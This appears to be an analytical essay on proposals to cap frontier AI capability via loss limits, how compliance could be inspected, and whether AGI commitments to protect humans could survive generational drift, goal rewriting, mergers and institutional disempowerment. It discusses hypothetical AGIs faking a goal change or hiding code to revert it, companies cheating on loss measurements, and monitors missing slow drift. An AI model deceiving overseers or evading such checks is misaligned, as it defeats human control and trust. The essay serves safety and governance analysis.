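The leading AI companies have begun to propose commitments of their own. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

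The measure is based on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next word fragment as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means a better model. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He would first require progress such as a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

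On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could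 end it whenever it chose.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If companies could not improve the earlier stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

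#### Whom the limits would bind

These limits would bind only the companies that agreed to them. They would not commit any AI to leaving humans land or energy, and other companies could continue development. In Mohseni's terms, the proposals are a way to use the power to halt development while humans still have it. They could give humans time to train AIs that care about them and to set up monitoring. They would not directly protect Earth from AGI industry or give humans title to resources in space.

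Governments could bind companies that would rather not join. OpenAI has asked them to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation in November. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. The call may still be sincere, but rivals have reason to wonder whether a limit would preserve the leader's advantage. Legislation may not come soon. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says nobody knows what pacing means in practice and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out how to define and enforce a better one.

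#### How anyone would see a breach

At present, each company calculates its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the figure or compare it with a rival's. Davidmanheim points out that comparison is also difficult because Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 125 fragments and the other into 200, their losses per fragment are 0.80 and 0.50. Only the second would fall below a limit of 0.70, even though both models predict the passage equally well.

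A shared test would remove much of this problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily prepare one, but they worry more about deliberate cheating. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite without making it much less capable. Inspectors would spot that trick at once, but they might have to read the training data and algorithms to find a subtler one.

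Breaking a limit could also give a company a sudden advantage. If companies keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using, one that breaks it can apply its discoveries all at once. In the two-AGI game, daily inspection works because a cheat can gain only a day's lead. A company with a year of unused discoveries might gain far more than that before anyone noticed. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict progress in training methods. They think the proposal would help even without this restriction, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

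Outside inspection has started on a small scale. In September, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track three measurements, including how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

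METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how such inspection works now. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of what it was based on.

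That may be good enough for a public report, but it is a poor basis for a promise between competitors. The companies could instead all give the same inspectors full access, and the inspectors would report only whether each company had kept to the limit. The inspectors would need to be independent of every company, and the companies would need to agree in advance what would happen if one exceeded the limit. Companies could set this up now, while people still run all of them. AGIs might later find such an arrangement useful for checking one another's factories, if they had reason to trust whoever ran it.

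## What must last through long periods of change

A promise that AGIs make before a race begins protects humans only while later AGIs keep it. Suppose each generation of AI systems has a probability *h* of dropping the promise for good. The chance that it survives *T* generations is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

For a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 generations, the chance of failure in each generation, *h*, has to be no more than about 1 in 100,000. If *h* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting that long is only 37 per cent. A thousand generations may not take long. AGIs that replaced themselves every six months would get through them in 500 years, and AGIs that did so every week would take less than 20 years.

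| Chance of dropping the promise in each generation | Survives 100 generations | Survives 1,000 generations | Survives 1,000,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

### Several guardians, and repair

Humans are safer if several AGIs guard the promise separately. Say that each of ten guardians has a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of abandoning it, and that any one of them is strong enough to protect humans alone. The chance that at least one still keeps the promise after 1,000 generations is

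1 − (1 − 0.37)^10 ≈ 0.99.

But nobody replaces the guardians that drop out, and after 10,000 generations the chance is down to about 1 in 2,200.

If guardians can restore one another, three do better than ten. Whenever one of the three abandons the promise, the other two bring it back into line in the next generation. The promise then fails only if at least two abandon it in the same generation, which has a probability of

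3*h*² − 2*h*³,

or about 3 in a million. Over 1,000 generations, that adds up to a 0.3 per cent chance of failure.

These figures assume that guardians fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per generation that they all fail at once, perhaps because of a flaw in a shared training method, the promise has about a 10 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 generations, however many guardians there are.

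Some commitments can survive a long lapse. For about 1,300 years, people have rebuilt the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan roughly every 20 years. They stopped for more than a century during civil wars, then started again because enough people still knew how to do it and wanted to. A commitment to keep people alive can't recover from a lapse in the same way, because the people who died during it would not come back.

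The risk of extinction therefore depends heavily on how long humans can survive a lapse. Suppose guardians abandon the promise once in 1,000 generations on average, but restore it in time to prevent extinction in 99 cases out of 100. The risk of extinction is then 1 in 100,000 per generation, which gives humans a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 generations. Shelters, food stores and settlements in several places would give the guardians more time to restore the promise.

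### The case that a promise can last

Any constant risk, however small, eventually destroys a promise. A promise can last indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century, 5 per cent in the second, and halves every century after that, the chance of lasting forever is

(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)… ≈ 0.81.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill calls a similar process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure it for another twenty, and then do the same for another forty. AGIs could entrench protection for humans in the same way if they got better at guarding it during each period.

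Human institutions have never been that stable, but MacAskill thinks the past is a poor guide here. Human rulers die, and they can't choose exactly what the next generation will value or make institutions carry out their wishes after they die. AGIs could live indefinitely and design their successors. Once they had discovered nearly every useful technology, new inventions would also stop upsetting the balance of power.

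MacAskill takes much of this argument from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it authority over military and police robots, and store copies of it in several places. As the working AGIs learned and changed, the original could check whether they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

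Storing copies works well because an AGI's goals are digital. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year. If AGIs keep three copies and correct any that differs from the other two, they lose the bit only when two copies change in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. With five copies, the probability is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

Copying the old goals perfectly is not enough, because AGIs also have to apply them to a world their makers never imagined. Hamilton's ghost could not settle a dispute about solar collectors in space until someone explained what they were, and might slant the explanation. An old AGI checking much more capable successors would likewise have to rely on them to explain what they were doing.

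MacAskill's main example has one dominant power, but he thinks rival countries could make a lasting treaty in much the same way. They would have to verify that every military and police AI on both sides was aligned with the treaty, which requires a far better understanding of how AIs work internally than anyone has now. A treaty between competing AGIs would need the same verification. If defence turns out to be much easier than attack, a balance of power could also last without a treaty. Whoever first held a star system might then keep it forever, so humans who got no share at the start might never get one.

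### Successors trained by their predecessors

Experiments on today's models give some reason to expect drift from one generation to the next. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) tested self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs. Aligned models could become misaligned even when the outputs they started from were safe, and the misalignment could grow over successive rounds even though the first model had seemed safe. AGIs should be much better than today's developers at testing their successors, but those successors will also be harder to test.

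Monitors can miss slow drift if they compare each model only with the one before it. Suppose an AGI's concern for humans falls by 0.1 per cent in each generation, and monitors react only to a fall of 1 per cent. They would never react, even though the concern would fall by 63 per cent over 1,000 generations. If they compared each model with the first, they would react after 11 generations. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for preserving alignment in self-improving AI, measures drift from the initial model for this reason.

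*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an AI that can revise its own method of improvement might also relax the criteria its successors have to meet. Developers therefore have to recheck each guarantee for the next version. Researchers have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate, but they don't yet know how to maintain alignment over a long series of updates.

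*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) uses information theory to argue that societies of AI agents that keep changing themselves inevitably lose their safety constraints if nothing outside the society corrects them. It also documents failures in Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, and in a smaller group. The loss resembles the game of telephone, in which players can't recover a detail that an earlier player left out unless they can check a written copy of the story. AGIs could avoid this loss if they kept a copy of their original constraints and let something outside the group enforce them.

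AGIs may have their own reasons to be careful about building superintelligence. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that as early AGIs become wiser, they might worry that superintelligence would not share their goals, and enforce a pause until they knew how to build it safely. One reader thought this unlikely because an AGI might not be attached to the values that training happened to give it, and expected any real AGI to press ahead. Competition makes a pause even harder because rivals that skip safety checks gain ground. This is especially true after a breakthrough, when a new design offers the largest gains and is hardest to check.

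### AGIs that rewrite their goals or merge

AGIs might also change their goals on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AGI that promises to reward Alice for cooperating, but whose promise isn't credible. If the AGI visibly rewrites its goals so that it would hate to break its word, Alice can trust it and cooperate, which leaves the AGI better off even by its old goals.

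In the early years, an AGI that needed humans' cooperation could make itself care about them, and it would go on caring after they had lost the power to reward it. Humans would need proof that the change was real, because the AGI could serve its old goals even better by pretending to change or by hiding a program that later changed it back.

Competition with rivals could later erode that care. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, AGIs meet in random pairs every day, and each gets more resources the more of its goals it devotes to winning others' trust. If falling slightly behind means death, each AGI keeps giving up its original goals until almost nothing is left of them, whether it started out caring about humans or paperclips.

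That result requires AGIs to have barely enough resources to survive, have the same technology and fail to agree on a limit. The *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) questions the broader claim that extreme competition would make AIs lose all their original values. AGIs with even a small surplus could spend some of it on what they originally wanted, including the little that humans need.

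AGIs may also settle their differences by merging, which can end their help for humans even if the merged AGI still cares somewhat about human welfare. In the example from Mohseni's model where humans need 10 per cent of all resources, an AGI that gives human welfare a weight of 0.98 leaves humans about 16 per cent, and one with a weight below about 0.91 leaves them nothing. If the first AGI merges with one whose weight is 0.5 and they average their goals, the merged AGI's weight is 0.74, so humans go from more than they need to nothing. Humans would be safer if the first AGI put their share into a separate trust before merging.

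A series of mergers can reverse an AGI's goal. Miller and colleagues describe one AGI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks, which agree to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third AGI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their merged goals the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The first AGI, which originally wanted only paperclips, now hates them. To prevent this, it should have made itself unwilling, at the first merger, to accept any later change that was worse by its original goals. An AGI that cares about humans would need the same safeguard before merging with another AGI.

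### When Earth becomes more valuable

A new technology could lead AGIs to break a promise to leave Earth its sunlight, even if their goals stay the same. Suppose an AGI would give up at most a millionth of its resources for human survival, and leaving Earth its sunlight takes one part in 2.2 billion. The AGI would still keep the promise if the technology made Earth 2,000 times as valuable compared with everything else, but not if it made Earth 3,000 times as valuable.

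Earth may also turn out to be more valuable than its share of sunlight suggests. It receives a tiny part of the Sun's light but has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. If AGIs learned to turn ordinary rock into excellent computers before they could reach other stars, sparing Earth would mean giving up a large part of the best material within reach.

People need most of Earth's rock only for its gravity, which keeps the air from escaping. They could live in rotating space habitats made from far less material. An AGI could therefore keep a promise to protect people long after it had become unwilling to protect Earth, so it would be prudent to obtain a promise for each and make sure that the promise to protect people does not depend on the promise to protect Earth.

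### Institutions that no longer need people

Laws and governments have changed throughout history, but they have always needed people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has done more than voting or other deliberate control to keep institutions roughly in line with what people want. States needed taxes, soldiers and educated workers, so they had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and both countries later became democracies. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they may refuse orders.

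AGIs could staff an institution without any of these limits, even if its founding documents committed it to serving humans. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a whole system can drift away from human interests while every AI in it follows its instructions. For example, in a water authority run by AGIs, one might install pumps where they will earn the most, another might repair the busiest pipes first, and a third might set prices to cover expenses. Each could do its job well while villages that use little water gradually lost their supply.

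Putting one institution in charge of protecting people from other institutions is itself dangerous. If AI takes people's jobs and a government supports them, they need its payments but it no longer needs their taxes, so it gains power over them as their influence over it declines. Humans would be in the same position if a single AGI managed everything they owned.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and omit that people also notice what is happening, organise and resist. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before anyone builds it, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. The objection is strong while people can still strike, vote and refuse to build things. Once AGIs do all the work, human protests would matter only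 if a powerful AGI sided with the protesters.

That AGI would first have to notice a decline that took centuries. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major business decisions AIs make. AGIs that protected humans could similarly track people's health, how much land they hold, and how often they win disputes. As with drift in a model, they should compare new figures with the original ones, since a small loss each year would look harmless.

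### Who counts as human

AGIs could also keep a promise to humans but change what they mean by "human". For example, they might exclude people with brain implants or edited genes and take those people's land without breaking the promise under the new definition. After a thousand human generations, or about 25,000 years, such a definition might exclude almost everyone's descendants.

A definition of "human" can also be too broad. Suppose scanned people count as human and all humans share their resources equally. If one scan copied itself and the number of copies doubled 33 times, the copies would outnumber everyone now alive and own more than half of those resources.

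Nesov's definition of the future of humanity can include minds that were never human, but it excludes alien AIs unless humanity would endorse them on reflection. This leaves the decision to the people the promise is meant to protect, though a persuasive AGI could influence what they endorsed. Two further rules would help people welcome new kinds of minds without losing what they live on. Nobody should lose protection because they or their ancestors changed, and part of the human share should be reserved for people with living bodies.

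### What has to stay the same

Most details of the arrangement can change, but four things have to last. AGIs might still be able to restore some of them after a lapse.

| What must last | What can change | Whether AGIs could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Some powerful AGIs that care about humans | Which AGIs they are and how they work | Only if some AGIs that care remain, or others have a reason to create them |
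| Humans' protected status | Particular laws, courts and governments | Yes, if humans are alive and have powerful allies |
| The ability to restrain dangerous newcomers | Inspectors, weapons and methods | Not once a newcomer is too strong |
| Enough resources for humans to live on | Where the resources are, who manages them and what technology they use | Yes, if humans survive the shortage and AGIs can spare other resources |

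If the four failed independently, each would need a 99.75 per cent chance of lasting for all of them to have a 99 per cent chance together. But they depend on one another. AGIs that care about humans can write a new law or replace lost farmland, but laws and farmland can't make an indifferent AGI care. The most important of the four to protect is therefore care for humans among AGIs strong enough to act on it.

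### Rules that are too hard to change

If nobody can change a rule, its mistakes may last. The US Constitution originally stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until then. If an AGI had enforced the 1789 Constitution exactly as its drafters understood it, and had blocked all later amendments, slavery might still be legal.

MacAskill worries that a society could entrench its moral errors even without a dictator. New generations have often rejected their parents' mistakes, perhaps because parents could not fully control their children's beliefs. People or AGIs that design their successors might remove that source of progress. If every new AGI had to care about humans exactly as today's AIs do, humans might be safer, but AGIs might never discover that this way of caring was wrong.

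How hard a rule should be to change depends on whether ruin is more likely to come from a mistake already in the rule or from a later change to it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rule contains a mistake that would eventually ruin human lives. If nobody can change the rule, the chance of ruin is 10 per cent. If people can change it, they would correct the mistake in time, but each generation would have a probability *a* of making a ruinous change. Over ten generations, the flexible rule is safer if *a* is below about 1 in 95, but over 1,000 generations, *a* has to be below about 1 in 9,500.

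This is a reason to keep rules fairly easy to change at first, while people are still finding mistakes, and make them firmer later. But AGIs could also use that early period to weaken protections for humans. It is probably safest to make a few rules firm from the start, choosing ones that leave other questions open, such as bans on killing people, altering them without their consent, or taking the resources reserved for them.

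Even the firm rules could allow changes that humans and several independent guardians approved after a long delay. If three bodies each had a 1 per cent chance of approving a ruinous proposal, and decided independently, all three would approve one in a million. An AGI that made a new proposal every day would still succeed about once every 2,700 years, so the rules would also have to limit how often anyone could propose changes.
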